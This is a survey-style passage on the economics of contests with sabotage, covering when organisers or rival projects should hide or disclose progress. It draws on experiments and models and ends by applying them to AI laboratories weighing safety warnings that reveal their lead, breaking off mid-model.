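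Secrecy has another drawback in a race to develop something that may be impossible. Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir study such races in *Designing Dynamic Contests*. A rival's progress is evidence that the project can succeed, although it may also discourage those who are behind. Contestants who hear nothing may give up on a feasible project. If there are three or more contestants, the organiser could announce that someone has passed a milestone without saying who, which would provide the evidence while making the leader harder to identify.

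### When the organiser cannot commit

All these policies assume that the organiser commits to a disclosure rule in advance. In *Feedback in Tournaments under Commitment Problems*, Gürtler and Harbring study an organiser who can't commit and decides whether to reveal the gap between two agents only after seeing it. This organiser wants as much effort as possible in the final period, and can withhold the gap but can't lie about it.

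Suppose the leader is equally likely to be zero, one, two or three steps ahead, and agents who know the gap put in 40, 30, 20 or 10 units of effort respectively. Agents who don't know it choose the average over the gaps they consider possible. If they learned nothing from silence, they would choose 25, so an organiser who sees a gap of zero or one would announce it and get 40 or 30. Agents who hear nothing would then infer a gap of two or three and choose 15. An organiser who sees a gap of two would therefore announce it as well, to get 20 instead of 15. That leaves only a gap of three unannounced, so agents who hear nothing choose 10.

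In unraveling, agents come to read an organiser's silence as bad news because organisers with good news disclose it. The agents end up fully informed even though nobody requires the organiser to disclose.

Unraveling stops partway if the organiser is sometimes unable to prove what the results are. Suppose this happens half the time, and agents can't tell inability from unwillingness. In equilibrium, the organiser announces gaps of zero and one when able to, and conceals gaps of two and three. Silence could now mean any of the four gaps, with each of the larger ones twice as likely as each of the smaller ones, so agents respond with (40 + 30 + 2 × 20 + 2 × 10)/6, or about 22 units. An organiser facing a gap of three therefore gets about 22 units from silence instead of 10. Gürtler and Harbring prove that an organiser who may be unable to communicate always has a cut-off of this kind, revealing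 close results and hiding lopsided ones.

If the organiser can lie without consequence, its announcements carry no information. Aoyagi and Ederer both point out that the organiser would always announce whatever gap produces the most effort, so the agents would ignore the announcement. This can protect a leader, because an organiser nobody believes can't direct sabotage at anyone. The protection applies when the organiser reports a supervisor's impressions, but not when it reports audited sales figures.

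If contestants can sabotage each other, an organiser who wants early effort must be unable to break the promise of secrecy. In the three-player game, everyone works in the last round whatever the standings, so the organiser can affect only the sabotage. Players who believe they are level carry out three attacks in total. A leader whom everyone can see is one step ahead of two level rivals suffers two attacks and, having no hope of winning, makes none. Once round one is over, an organiser who has verifiable results and cares only about the remaining output would therefore reveal that leader to prevent one attack. Players who expect this won't take the lead in the first place, and the idle equilibrium returns.

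Aoyagi suggests several ways to make a promise credible. The organiser can hand evaluation to a personnel department that doesn't benefit from the contestants' effort, or have several people evaluate so that their reports can be checked against one another. An organiser who runs many contests also has a reputation to protect. Total silence is the easiest policy to enforce, because any announcement breaks it. To check a partial policy, someone has to compare what the organiser announced with what the organiser knew.

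### How much secrecy is enough

Chowdhury and Gürtler warn that organisers often can't stop the flow of information completely, so the standings may not stay secret. In many workplaces, people also know their own results and share them with colleagues.

Secrecy doesn't have to be perfect to encourage early work. Suppose the standings in the three-player game with sabotage only in round two may leak to everyone after round one. A player who idles while the other two work ends up one step behind both. The idler can expect 81 if the standings leak, because the leaders attack each other, but finishes behind and gets nothing if they don't. Working is worth 51 either way, so idling is better only if the chance of a leak is above 51/81, or 63 per cent. A player who expects the others to idle should work unless the chance of a leak is above 70 per cent, since working alone is worth 171 without a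 leak and nothing with one. These thresholds depend on this very simple game, in which a single hidden step can decide the contest. Where a lead is worth less, a smaller risk of a leak would deter early work.

Standings are harder to hide when contests are repeated. Organisers usually announce the winners, and Chowdhury and Gürtler note that rivals can easily infer who the top performers are and remember them in the next contest. They suggest occasionally bringing in new contestants of unknown ability. Chen identified another advantage of outside candidates. Employees can sabotage their colleagues but not an outsider, so the possibility of losing a promotion to an outsider makes productive effort more attractive relative to sabotage.

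Hiding interim results does little to prevent targeted sabotage when contestants already know who is ablest, as they do in Münster's model, or when they all saw who had a head start.

### Changing the prizes instead

An organiser who can't hide the leader may be able to make the leader a less attractive target. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a proposal by Yumoto to give the same prize to every contestant except the one who finishes last. Sabotage then shifts to the weakest contestants, so able people become willing to enter, and everyone has a reason to work early to avoid falling behind.

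The three-player game shows how the change protects a leader, though this calculation is again not Gürtler and Münster's. Suppose the organiser splits the 180 into two prizes of 90 and shows everyone the standings. One player is a step ahead of two level rivals before the last round. The rivals now compete with each other for the second prize, and in one equilibrium they attack each other and leave the leader alone. Each rival expects 45 − 9 = 36, and a rival who attacked the leader instead would finish last. The leader collects 90, whereas the same lead was worth nothing with a single prize. Three players who stay level can expect at most 60 each on average, so taking an early lead is now worthwhile.

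Two prizes don't guarantee this result, because in another equilibrium both rivals attack the leader, who strikes back at one of them at random and expects 36. That is better than nothing but less than the leader could expect from staying level. Even so, when a straggler only has to avoid last place, the other straggler is an obvious target.

Whether to change the prizes depends on what the contest is for. *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* points out that sabotage in winner-take-all contests can even out contestants' chances of winning and make it hard to tell who is best. Rewarding everyone but the last protects the most able contestants, but it gives them little reason to outdo one another once they are safe from finishing last. It is also impossible when there is only one indivisible prize, such as a single vacancy.

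## Experiments that varied what contestants could see

The models predict that hiding the standings will protect leaders and encourage early work. This is hard to test with field evidence. Saboteurs rarely leave records, so most of the data come from sport. Dato and Nieken (2018) point out in *Gender Differences in Sabotage* that contestants in sport can usually see the score. In a laboratory, experimenters can show the standings to some groups, hide them from others and compare the results.

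### Three players, with and without a ranking

Gürtler and colleagues tested their own theory by varying whether participants could see the standings. Three people competed over more than one round, and each sabotage decision was yes or no. When the standings were visible, whoever led at the start of the final round suffered more sabotage than the others, and the prospect of this discouraged early effort. Concealing the standings raised early effort. Chowdhury and Gürtler, whose survey shares an author with the experiment, report the direction of these effects but not their size.

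The mathematics of the three-player game left open whether players would settle on the leader as their target. In the experiment, participants mostly did, as Gürtler and Münster had expected.

This is the most direct test of hiding the leader's identity. But concealing the standings also hid how large the lead was, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered more.

### Ranking people who have nothing to win

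*The Dark Side of Competition for Status* (Charness, Masclet and Villeval, 2013) describes an experiment with 585 students in France. In each of ten periods, the students joined a new group of three and spent two minutes decoding numbers into letters. Everyone earned about €1 per period regardless of output, and could read a magazine instead of decoding.

One set of participants saw only their own score. A second set also saw the scores and ranking of their group at the end of each period. A third set saw the ranking and could then pay five cents a point to lower either partner's score, without the victim learning who had done it. A fourth could pay the same price to inflate their own score.

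| What participants could see and do | Average score from work | Average final score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own score only | 23.2 | 23.2 |
| Ranking | 28.8 | 28.8 |
| Ranking, and could inflate own score | 28.1 | 29.0 |
| Ranking, and could sabotage | 25.5 | 25.1 |

Showing the ranking raised output by about a quarter, and allowing sabotage removed two-thirds of that gain. The average final score was 3.7 points lower than with a ranking alone. Sabotage itself accounted for only 0.4 of those points, and the rest were lost because people did less work. The share of participants who did nothing in a period was 0.6 per cent with a ranking alone and 8 per cent when sabotage was possible, which is about the same as with no ranking.

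This happened with only 7 per cent of participants buying sabotage in a typical period, although 35 per cent did so at least once. The saboteurs had no money to gain, so Charness and colleagues conclude that some people care enough about rank itself to pay for it.

Among these saboteurs, the person in second place tended to attack the leader, but the person in last place tended to attack the person in second. This makes sense when each step up the ranking is worth something, which isn't the case in a contest with a single prize.

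How the experimenters displayed the ranking also affected sabotage. In some sessions, the top performer's screen showed a gold medal and the bottom performer's showed a donkey hat. Participants in these sessions bought an average of 1.07 points of sabotage per period, compared with 0.41 in sessions that gave the same ranking information without the symbols.

Charness and colleagues also ran a version in which participants knew their own score exactly but saw each partner's score with a random error of up to two points either way. Sabotage did not fall. In a typical period 17.5 per cent of participants bought some, against 13.8 per cent with exact scores, and the difference was not statistically significant. This was a weak form of secrecy, because an error of two points in a score of about 25 would conceal the order only when scores were very close.

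The main comparison is between no ranking and a full one, but contestants could commit sabotage only when they saw an exact or approximate ranking. The experiment therefore shows that sabotage can cancel much of the benefit of feedback, but not how much sabotage would remain if contestants could not see the standings at all.

### Showing two rivals the gap

Dato and Nieken made that comparison in contests between two people. They recruited 384 students, 96 for each of four treatments. Each student encoded words into numbers for five minutes, then chose how many points to take off the opponent's score, from 0 to 70. Removing 35 points cost €2.50, and removing 70 cost €10. The winner received €15 and the loser €6. Students played five times against different opponents, and the experimenters paid them for one contest chosen at random.

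In the baseline treatment, students chose their sabotage knowing only their own score. In the treatment Dato and Nieken call "info", students also saw their opponent's score. Comparing the two treatments tests the effect of hiding who was ahead and by how much.

In sessions that mixed men and women, contestants who could see their opponent's score sabotaged somewhat more. Men's average rose from 23 points to 30, and women's from 13 to 14. The men's increase fell just short of statistical significance, so this is weak evidence that hiding the score reduces sabotage overall.

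The evidence that information changed when people attacked is clearer. Among students who could see both scores, a close contest raised sabotage by an estimated 10.5 points. Among those who had to guess the gap, the estimate was 3.8 points and not statistically significant. Whether a student was ahead or behind made no detectable difference in either treatment. These results fit Amegashie's two-player model, in which sabotage is most useful when the race is close.

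Secrecy may have had a limited effect on the total because the students could estimate what they weren't told. Their average guesses about the opponent's score were very accurate. Anyone who has done a task knows roughly how well a similar person is likely to do it, so an organiser who hides scores withholds less information.

### A noisy signal about sabotage

Dato and Nieken mainly wanted to know why men sabotaged more than women, a difference Gürtler and colleagues had also found. Men expected more sabotage from their opponents. In the info treatment, they expected to lose 28 points on average, compared with 19 for women. People who expected more sabotage also committed more. It is hard to tell from this alone which caused which, since people who plan to sabotage may excuse it by claiming to expect the same.

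In a third treatment, Dato and Nieken therefore gave students some evidence about what to expect by showing them, before they chose, a chart of how often earlier participants in the opponent's position had chosen low, medium or high sabotage. A student who was 15 points ahead, for example, saw what people who were well behind had done. The chart was a noisy signal because it described other people's choices, not the current opponent's.

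After seeing the chart, men and women no longer differed significantly in how much sabotage they expected or committed. Students who saw the chart also learned to expect more sabotage in close contests than in lopsided ones. The estimated difference was 23 points, compared with 5 points among students who had seen the scores but not the chart.

The signal gave students information about their rivals' conduct but nothing new about the standings. Its effect suggests that people attack partly because of what they think others will do, so an organiser who publishes information about past sabotage may change how much sabotage occurs. Whether that helps depends on what people believed before. In the baseline treatment, both men and women expected to suffer more sabotage than they inflicted. Accurate information might reassure people who overestimate the danger, but it could equally alarm people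 who had not thought about it.

### What people infer from silence

Gürtler and Harbring tested how contestants respond to an organiser's silence, using 180 students and contests in which sabotage was impossible. In each group, one student acted as the organiser and two competed for a prize. The computer gave one competitor a head start of 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 points. Only the organiser saw the head start, and chose whether to reveal it. The organiser earned more when the competitors worked harder.

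In half the sessions, the organiser could always reveal the head start. Theory predicts complete unraveling in these sessions, with organisers hiding at most the largest head start and competitors choosing an effort of 12 when told nothing.

| Head start | Organisers who revealed it | Average effort when revealed | Predicted effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 75% | 63 | 60 |
| 20 | 63% | 47 | 48 |
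| 40 | 39% | 47 | 36 |
| 60 | 32% | 56 | 24 |
| 80 | 40% | 30 | 12 |
| Not revealed | – | 46 | 12 |

Organisers understood that they should reveal small head starts, but they hid larger ones much more often than the theory predicts. They had little reason to reveal the larger ones, because competitors' effort averaged 46 when the organiser revealed nothing. That was nearly four times the prediction and well above the 30 they chose when told the head start was 80. The high average effort after a revealed head start of 60 is less reliable, because organisers seldom revealed one.

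In the other sessions, an organiser who tried to reveal the head start succeeded only a third of the time, so silence was weaker evidence of a lopsided contest. Average effort after silence was 52, compared with 46 in the sessions above. The theory predicts a rise, but this one was small and only weakly significant. The organisers did not expect a difference, and they showed no sign of learning to reveal more over the nine rounds.

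Silence in this experiment hid both who was ahead and by how much, but the organisers' decisions depended on the size of the lead. The experiment had no sabotage option, so its results can't show whether silence protects a leader from attack. They suggest that inexperienced people infer much less from silence than the theory assumes.

### Hiding how many rivals there are

An organiser can also conceal the number of contestants. Stäbler (2024), in *Disclosure Policy in Contests with Sabotage and Group Size Uncertainty*, studied contests with three or five potential entrants, each of whom entered with a probability of 25 or 75 per cent. Participants could spend money to improve their own performance or to lower everyone else's, which the instructions called "Option A" and "Option B". The experimenter gave more to charity when the group performed better, so that sabotage destroyed something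 of value. Each participant made decisions both with and without knowing how many others had entered.

Average effort and sabotage were generally the same whether or not contestants knew how many rivals they had, but total performance was higher when they didn't know. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a contestant is alone half the time and faces one rival the other half. Contestants who know they are alone do nothing, while those who know they have a rival choose 20 units of effort and 10 of sabotage. If each unit of sabotage cancels one unit of effort, performance is 0 when alone and 10 with a rival, an average of 5. Contestants who don't know choose 10 units of effort and 5 of sabotage every time, so performance is 10 when alone and 5 with a rival, an average of 7.5. Average effort and sabotage are the same in both cases, but performance is higher in the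 second because half the sabotage is chosen by contestants who have no rival to harm.

The benefit of secrecy depends on a real chance of having no rivals. In Stäbler's four combinations of group size and entry probability, a contestant's chance of being alone was 0.4, 6, 32 or 56 per cent. Secrecy raised total performance in every case except the 0.4 per cent one, and it also raised sabotage slightly in the 56 per cent case.

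When participants knew the number of contestants, they sabotaged less in larger groups, as theory predicts. But groups of three, four and five all sabotaged more than predicted, and Stäbler argues that sabotage is not necessarily the "small number" phenomenon that Konrad described.

This experiment had no interim standings and no way to single out one rival, so it provides no direct evidence about protecting a leader. Its result would also be of little use in a race between two states or AI projects that know about each other, since neither believes it might be the only contestant.

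### What carries over to contests with higher stakes

The small number of players in these experiments carries over most easily to contests outside the lab, because many important contests have only two or three serious contestants. The experiment by Gürtler and colleagues is the better guide when there are three, and Dato and Nieken's is better when there are two.

Extrapolating to very large stakes is much harder. Winning one of Dato and Nieken's contests was worth €9 more than losing it. Charness and colleagues argue that people who sabotage for so little would do more of it for larger rewards, and Harbring and Irlenbusch did find more sabotage when the gap between prizes was wider. But sabotage in the laboratory had a known price and always worked, while a state that attacks another's research project might fail and might start a war. The experiments are therefore better evidence about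 whom people attack, and when, than about how often attacks would happen.

The participants were also individuals, some of whom had scruples about sabotage. In Dato and Nieken's info treatment, 24 per cent of women and 9 per cent of men never sabotaged in any of their five contests, whether or not it would have been profitable. A government or company can assign sabotage to someone more willing, so the laboratory results may understate the danger. But an organisation may be less likely than an irritated student to pay for an attack that gains it only rank.

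Harbring, Irlenbusch and colleagues (2004), in *Sabotage in Asymmetric Contests*, varied whether victims learned who had sabotaged them. Three players chose whether to raise each other's costs before competing for a prize. Theory predicted maximum sabotage in every version if players cared only about money. However, when victims could identify their saboteurs, sabotage fell and victims retaliated. This deterrent is missing when sabotage is hard to attribute, which makes it more important not to show potential saboteurs who is leading.

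Anonymity doesn't necessarily prevent retaliation. In the experiment by Charness and colleagues, people who had been sabotaged in one period committed more sabotage in the next, even though they had new partners and didn't know who had attacked them. A victim in a race among three states might likewise retaliate against the wrong one. If there are only two states, a victim who is sure that a failure was sabotage has an obvious suspect, so the difficulty is telling sabotage from an accident. Exposing saboteurs also carries a risk. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite an experiment by Bolle and colleagues in which attacks could escalate when people were able to retaliate against retaliation.

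Secrecy was also easier to maintain in the laboratory, where the experimenters controlled what participants learned about the standings and there were no spies or trade press to consult. Real rivals can combine several imperfect sources, and the results with blurred scores in the experiment by Charness and colleagues suggest that slightly inaccurate standings may be enough for a saboteur. Professional analysts would probably also be more suspicious of silence than Gürtler and Harbring's students were. A leader who stops publishing results should therefore expect less protection than those students' reactions suggest.

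## When a contestant decides what to reveal about itself

A contestant who hides its progress is trying to win, whereas an organiser who hides the standings usually wants more effort from everyone. The contestant therefore cares about how each rival would react to the news. A rival who learns that it is far behind may give up, which is a reason to reveal a lead. But the rival may instead work faster to catch up, or sabotage the leader, which are reasons to hide the lead.

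### Weighing discouragement against pursuit and sabotage

Suppose a leader can either prove its lead to a single rival or stay silent. Revealing the lead raises its chance of winning if

q · G > (1 − q) · A + S

Here q is the probability that the news makes the rival give up, and G is how much the leader's chance of winning then rises. If the rival speeds up instead, the leader's chance falls by A. The last term, S, is the expected loss from any extra sabotage the news provokes. G, A and S are in percentage points, and the numbers below are invented.

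| | Contestable lead | Lead nearly safe from effort and sabotage | Lead nearly safe from effort only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of winning if silent | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that the rival gives up, q | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| Gain if it gives up, G | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| Loss if it speeds up, A | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| Loss from extra sabotage, S | 8 | 1 | 12 |
| q · G | 6 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| (1 − q) · A + S | 18.5 | 1.2 | 12.2 |
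| Chance of winning if it reveals | 47.5% | 96% | 85% |

The leader in the first column should conceal its lead, and the leader in the second should reveal it. If nobody could overturn the lead, revealing it could not make victory more likely, but the leader could slow down and save money once its rivals had left.

In the last column, sabotage can still overturn the lead, though honest work hardly can. A rival who has given up on catching up may see sabotage as its only remaining chance, so news that raises q can also raise S.

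Ding assumes that an advanced laboratory loses more from being pursued than a less advanced one, because it has a valuable lead to lose. Among contestants whose leads can still be challenged, those furthest ahead therefore have the most reason to hide their progress.

### Revealing a breakthrough in a patent race

In *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, Kocourek (2021) works out how a rival would react instead of assuming it. Two firms compete for a patent, and each needs two breakthroughs to win. At every moment, each firm chooses how much effort to put in. More effort brings breakthroughs sooner, but its cost rises with the square of effort. A firm can prove that it has made its first breakthrough without giving away the technology, as SpaceX does when it launches a rocket in public. Neither firm can sabotage the other.

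The figures below come from solving Kocourek's equations for two firms that can see each other's position, with a patent worth 1, a cost multiplier of 1 and a discount rate of 0.1. Effort is the expected number of breakthroughs per unit of time.

| The firm's own position | Effort if its rival has no breakthrough | Effort if its rival has one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No breakthrough yet | 0.35 | 0.25 |
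| One breakthrough | 0.47 | 0.70 |

When a rival makes a breakthrough, a firm with none cuts its effort by almost a third, but a firm that already has one raises its effort by nearly half because the two are now level. A firm therefore gains from revealing a breakthrough if its rival will stay behind for a long time, and loses if the rival has caught up or soon will.

When firms can't see each other's progress, each estimates it from the time that has passed. The probability that a silent rival has made its first breakthrough rises at first but levels off below 100 per cent, because a rival that had made one long ago would probably have patented by now. As that probability rises, a firm with no breakthrough gradually works less and a firm with one works more.

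Whether a firm reveals its breakthrough depends on how difficult the research is. Kocourek measures difficulty as the cost multiplier times the discount rate, divided by the value of the patent. He finds three cases:

- Above a difficulty of about 0.17, the first firm to make a breakthrough reveals it at once. The rival will probably be stuck for a long time, so discouraging it is worthwhile.
- Below about 0.11, nobody reveals anything, because each firm expects the other to catch up quickly.
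- In between, each firm would prefer the other to speak first. A successful firm reveals its breakthrough only with some probability, and after a certain date it keeps quiet for good.

These thresholds are easier to interpret in terms of what a firm with no competitor would expect to earn from the start of the project. Firms reveal immediately if that amount is less than 26.3 per cent of the patent's value, and never reveal if it is more than 34.8 per cent.

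In these cases, a firm never reveals a breakthrough after its rival has revealed one, because proof that the race is level would only make the rival work harder. The firm that reveals first therefore gives up information and gets none in return. If both firms have succeeded, the one that stayed silent is better off.

Kocourek also considers firms that differ. A firm is more willing to reveal a breakthrough if everyone thinks it may have a head start. In one of his examples, effort costs one firm twice as much as it costs the other. The firm with the lower cost reveals any early breakthrough immediately, while the other never reveals one.

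Kocourek finds the case for disclosure strongest when research is hard, because a discouraged rival then stays behind for a long time. Adding sabotage to this model would weaken the case most in those same conditions, because the leader also needs a long time to finish and remains exposed to attack throughout.

According to Ding, a 2026 paper of the same title by Kocourek and Kováč sets out when revealing progress discourages a rival from continuing.

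### News that a project can succeed

A rival in Kocourek's model already knows the patent is achievable, unlike the contestants Bimpikis and colleagues studied. Shao, Wu and Zhang (2026) study milestones that show both that a project is feasible and that the leader is further ahead. According to Ding, they find that firms disclose such milestones when evidence of the lead deters rivals more than evidence of feasibility encourages them.

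Suppose a rival must spend 20 to stay in a race for a prize of 100. It thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the project is feasible and, if so, a 50 per cent chance that it will finish first. Its expected winnings are 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25, so it stays in. The leader then announces a milestone that proves the project feasible. If the rival now puts its chance of finishing first at 30 per cent, its expected winnings rise to 30 and it has more reason to continue. If it puts that chance at 15 per cent, its expected winnings fall to 15 and it drops out. Because the announcement doubles the probability that the project is feasible, it makes the race less attractive only if it more than halves the rival's chance of finishing first.

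The same announcement may therefore discourage rivals in an established field, where everyone knows what is possible, and attract them in a new one. Rumours can attract rivals even if the leader announces nothing. Ding cites the example of OpenAI, which by its own account began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours that outsiders had made a breakthrough.

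*Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures* (Zhang, 2023) provides field evidence from drug development. It uses project-level data on clinical trials to examine how firms responded when a competitor disclosed that it had started an early-phase trial. Firms invested less in that therapeutic area if the competitor was strong and more if it was weak. They may see a weak competitor's trial as a sign that the area is promising and still think they can win the race. If so, a small project that advertises its progress is more likely to attract competitors than to scare them off.

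Disclosure can also teach a rival how to do the work. In Gill's *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, a leader may still disclose to show that it is committed to the project, which may persuade a rival to leave. When competition in the product market is weak, leaders reveal results that are promising enough but may keep very good ones secret. They become more secretive the more disclosure helps rivals.

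### Sending a rival down a faster route

Rivals may respond to a leader's progress by changing what they work on. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) studies two firms that can develop a product with an old technology or first search for a better one. Its example is the race for a COVID-19 vaccine, in which some firms used established viral vectors and others worked on messenger RNA.

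Suppose a firm needs, on average, ten months to finish a product with the old technology, or five months to find a new technology and two more to finish the product with it. Both firms therefore start by searching, and one of them finds the new technology first. If its rival doesn't learn of the discovery and keeps searching, the rival has a 14.3 per cent chance of winning, because it must find the new technology before the leader finishes and then win an even race. If the rival does learn of the discovery, it can switch to developing with the old technology and raise its chance to 16.7 per cent. Revealing the discovery thus lowers the leader's chance of winning by 2.4 percentage points, even though the rival has learned nothing about how the new technology works.

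The leader might still want to patent the discovery and license it to the rival for a fee. If both firms used it, they would finish in one month on average instead of 1.7, saving 1.4 in total if each spends 1 a month on the race. But a rival who knows about the discovery has a better alternative to buying a licence, so the leader can't charge as much. The saving is the same whatever the prize, so in this example concealment is better once 2.4 per cent of the prize exceeds that saving, which happens when the prize is above 58. This assumes that the leader can safely keep using a discovery it hides.

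Kim and Poggi prove that firms conceal discoveries when the prize is large and the law strongly protects prior users, letting them keep using a technology even if someone else patents it. If that protection is weak or the prize is moderate, firms patent and license their discoveries. Beyond a certain point, larger prizes can therefore slow innovation, because firms stop sharing what they find.

### Promising in advance to disclose spending

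All these firms decide what to reveal after they know how well they have done. Baik and Kim (2025) instead let two firms decide beforehand whether to commit to disclosing how much they spend on research. Ding reports that both firms choose to commit, whether they later compete on quantity or price.

When firms compete over quantities, a likely reason to reveal spending is to discourage rivals. A rival that sees a firm spend heavily on cutting production costs will expect that firm to sell more and plan to sell less itself. When firms compete over prices, visible spending may instead provoke price cuts, and each firm may prefer an arrangement that makes both hold back. Unless it had committed in advance, a firm would be tempted to publish its spending only when the figure suited it.

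Sengupta (2016), in *Investment Secrecy and Competitive R&D*, reaches a different conclusion for two firms that compete on price after research with uncertain results. Each firm's actual production costs are private. Investment, industry profit and social welfare are all higher when neither firm can see the other's research spending. Whether firms benefit from revealing their spending therefore depends on what else they know about each other. Neither result accounts for saboteurs, who could use the spending figures to guess which rival is most dangerous.

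### When silence points to the leader

Staying silent protects a leader only if rivals don't work out why it is silent. In the contests that Gürtler and Harbring studied, an organiser's silence suggested a lopsided race because organisers preferred to announce close ones. Among contestants who fear sabotage, those who are behind have good reason to speak. If they can prove they are behind, their disclosures can expose a leader who has revealed nothing.

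Suppose a project is equally likely to be at any of five levels of progress, from 0 to 4, and the harm it expects from sabotage equals the level that rivals think it has reached. If no project reveals its level, rivals assume an average of 2. Projects at levels 0 and 1 then gain by proving how little they have done. Once they do, the silent projects average 3, so those at level 2 gain by disclosing too, and this unraveling continues until only projects at level 4 are silent.

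Three conditions can stop this unraveling. The table applies each of them to the same example.

| Condition | Projects that stay silent | Level that rivals infer from silence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every project can prove its level at no cost | Level 4 | 4 |
| No project can prove its level | All | 2 |
| Proof costs a project 1.2 | Levels 2, 3 and 4 | 3 |
| Half of projects can't prove their level, and rivals don't know which | Those that can't, plus the rest at levels 3 and 4 | 2.4 |

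Lack of proof is probably the most common obstacle to disclosure. Kocourek assumes that a firm can prove it has made a breakthrough but not that it hasn't. For example, a company can film a working prototype but can't prove that it isn't hiding one. This helps the leader and hurts everyone else, since saboteurs may attack a weak project that can't prove it is weak.

A project that proves it is behind may also lose investors and staff. Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti identify another drawback of disclosure in races to be first, where a firm known to disclose less gains an advantage over its rival. A project that has reached a dead end may also prefer not to admit it. Kocourek describes a model by Akcigit and Liu in which a firm abandons a bad line of research but says nothing, so that its rival will keep wasting money on it.

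The last condition, which economists associate with a 1985 paper by Ronald Dye, is that rivals are unsure whether a silent project has anything to report. The project may not have measured its progress, or it may have no results that outsiders could check. A leader at level 4 can then hide among such projects by staying silent, and in the example rivals treat it as if it were at level 2.4.

How rivals interpret silence also depends on which motive is more common. If most leaders reveal their progress to discourage rivals, a silent project looks weak, and a leader who fears sabotage can hide easily. If most leaders stay silent because they fear sabotage, rivals will suspect that a silent project is ahead.

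### Whether people draw the inference

The students in Gürtler and Harbring's experiment reacted much less to silence than the theory predicts. Other experiments help show where the reasoning fails, although none involves sabotage.

*Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning* (Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, 2025) describes a game in which workers differ in productivity and can pay to prove how productive they are. Workers who prove it earn their productivity minus the cost of proof. The others earn the average productivity of everyone who stays silent. A formula sets the wages, so the imaginary employers always interpret silence correctly, and any failure must come from the workers. In an earlier version of the experiment, 83.3 per cent of workers should have disclosed, but only slightly more than half did.

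Benndorf and colleagues suspected that the participants were not thinking enough steps ahead. The most productive workers gain from disclosing whatever the others do. Those further down gain only if the workers above them disclose, so they have to predict what those workers will do. The experimenters therefore made the game easier in two ways. Some groups could watch each other's current choices for five minutes and change their own at any time. Some also paid less to disclose, so that one person's decision not to disclose could no longer stop everyone below from disclosing. With both changes, 95 per cent disclosed.

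Like the groups who could watch each other, contestants in a long race can often see who has published results and respond, so unraveling doesn't require anyone to think many steps ahead. But it does depend on the weakest projects disclosing first. If proof takes substantial resources and they don't bother with it, the slightly stronger projects have less reason to disclose, and the leader remains hidden.

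People who receive information also make mistakes. Benndorf and colleagues review an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) in which both sides were human. Receivers were not suspicious enough of senders who stayed silent, so senders could safely withhold unfavourable information. Feedback brought both sides closer to the predicted behaviour, which suggests that experienced rivals would be harder to fool.

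Outside the laboratory, companies also respond to competition by changing what they disclose. Kao (2025) found that the approval of a competitor's drug made a pharmaceutical firm 13 per cent less likely to report its own clinical trial results. To interpret a firm's silence, an observer therefore needs to know what its competitors have just done.

### Bluffing in both directions

A trailing contestant may falsely claim progress to make rivals give up, and a leader may pretend to be behind to avoid pursuit and sabotage. As with an organiser's unverifiable announcements, rivals have little reason to believe either claim without evidence, because contestants would make it whatever their position.

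False claims of progress can succeed if they are rare. Suppose one project in five has made a breakthrough and announces it, and a rival gives up if it is at least 60 per cent sure that an announcement is true. If a quarter of the other projects also claimed a breakthrough, only half of all announcements would be true, and the rival would carry on. Announcements stop working once more than one in six of the projects without a breakthrough bluff. Honest leaders who want to discourage rivals then need proof that bluffers can't imitate, such as a public demonstration.

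Bluffing about progress is also dangerous when rivals respond to a lead by sabotaging the leader, because the bluffer attracts sabotage without having the leader's advantage. The bluff may instead spur rivals to work faster when the bluffer is already behind. Bluffing makes the most sense when sabotage is difficult and rivals are already close to giving up.

A leader who wants to pass as weak usually has to act as a weak contestant would, which is why the able employees in Ishida's model stay idle. Matsuno (2024), in *Disclosure, Signaling, and First-Mover (Dis)advantage*, analyses a similar pretence in a product market. A leading firm knows how strong demand is and moves before a follower, who tries to infer demand from the leader's disclosed output. The leader therefore has an incentive to cut production so that demand looks weak, and may end up producing and earning less than the follower.

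The reveal-or-hide inequality limits how much a leader should give up for this kind of disguise. For the contestable lead in the first example, exposure would cut the chance of winning from 60 to 47.5 per cent, so even a perfect disguise is worth no more than 12.5 per cent of the prize. A research project that delays a profitable product to look less advanced could easily lose more than that. If so, it should release the product and accept the risk, or find a way to sell it that reveals less about its research.

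## Safety warnings that also signal progress

Even a laboratory that wants to hide its lead may have good reason to publish evidence that its work has become dangerous. A warning gives others time to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws that a new AI model could exploit. But dangerous capabilities tend to appear in advanced projects, so a competitor that reads the warning may conclude that it is falling behind.

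Ding models a laboratory whose safety warnings also reveal its progress. The laboratory does not want to reveal that progress and issues a warning only because defenders can act on it, whereas the firms in Kocourek's patent race reveal a breakthrough to discourage a rival.

### What each side stands to gain

The laboratory privately knows whether it has verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and whether it is advanced, meaning it has reached a milestone that gives it a contestable lead. Among laboratories with evidence of danger, a share q are advanced. The share is lower among laboratories without such evidence.

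A laboratory with evidence can publish a warning or stay silent. The warning proves the danger but includes no performance figures and no technical instructions. Compared with silence, it is worth

b − k − K · x

to the laboratory. Here b is the benefit of warning, which includes a lower risk of an accident that would hurt the laboratory too, plus any outside reward. The cost of checking the evidence and removing details that attackers could use is k, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and C. K is what the laboratory loses if its rival speeds up, and x is the chance that a warning makes the rival do so. The loss is K_H for an advanced laboratory, which has a lead to protect, and a smaller amount, K_L, for a less advanced one.

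The rival then decides whether to keep to its schedule or bring forward its next investment, such as a training run. After a warning, speeding up is worth

v − c − h

to the rival. The commercial gain, v, is v_H if the laboratory is advanced and only v_L if it is not. Speeding up costs c in any case, and the proven danger adds h, because rushing is riskier when the technology is known to be hazardous. The rival therefore speeds up only if its posterior belief that the laboratory is advanced is at least

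u = (c + h − v_L) / (v_H − v_L)

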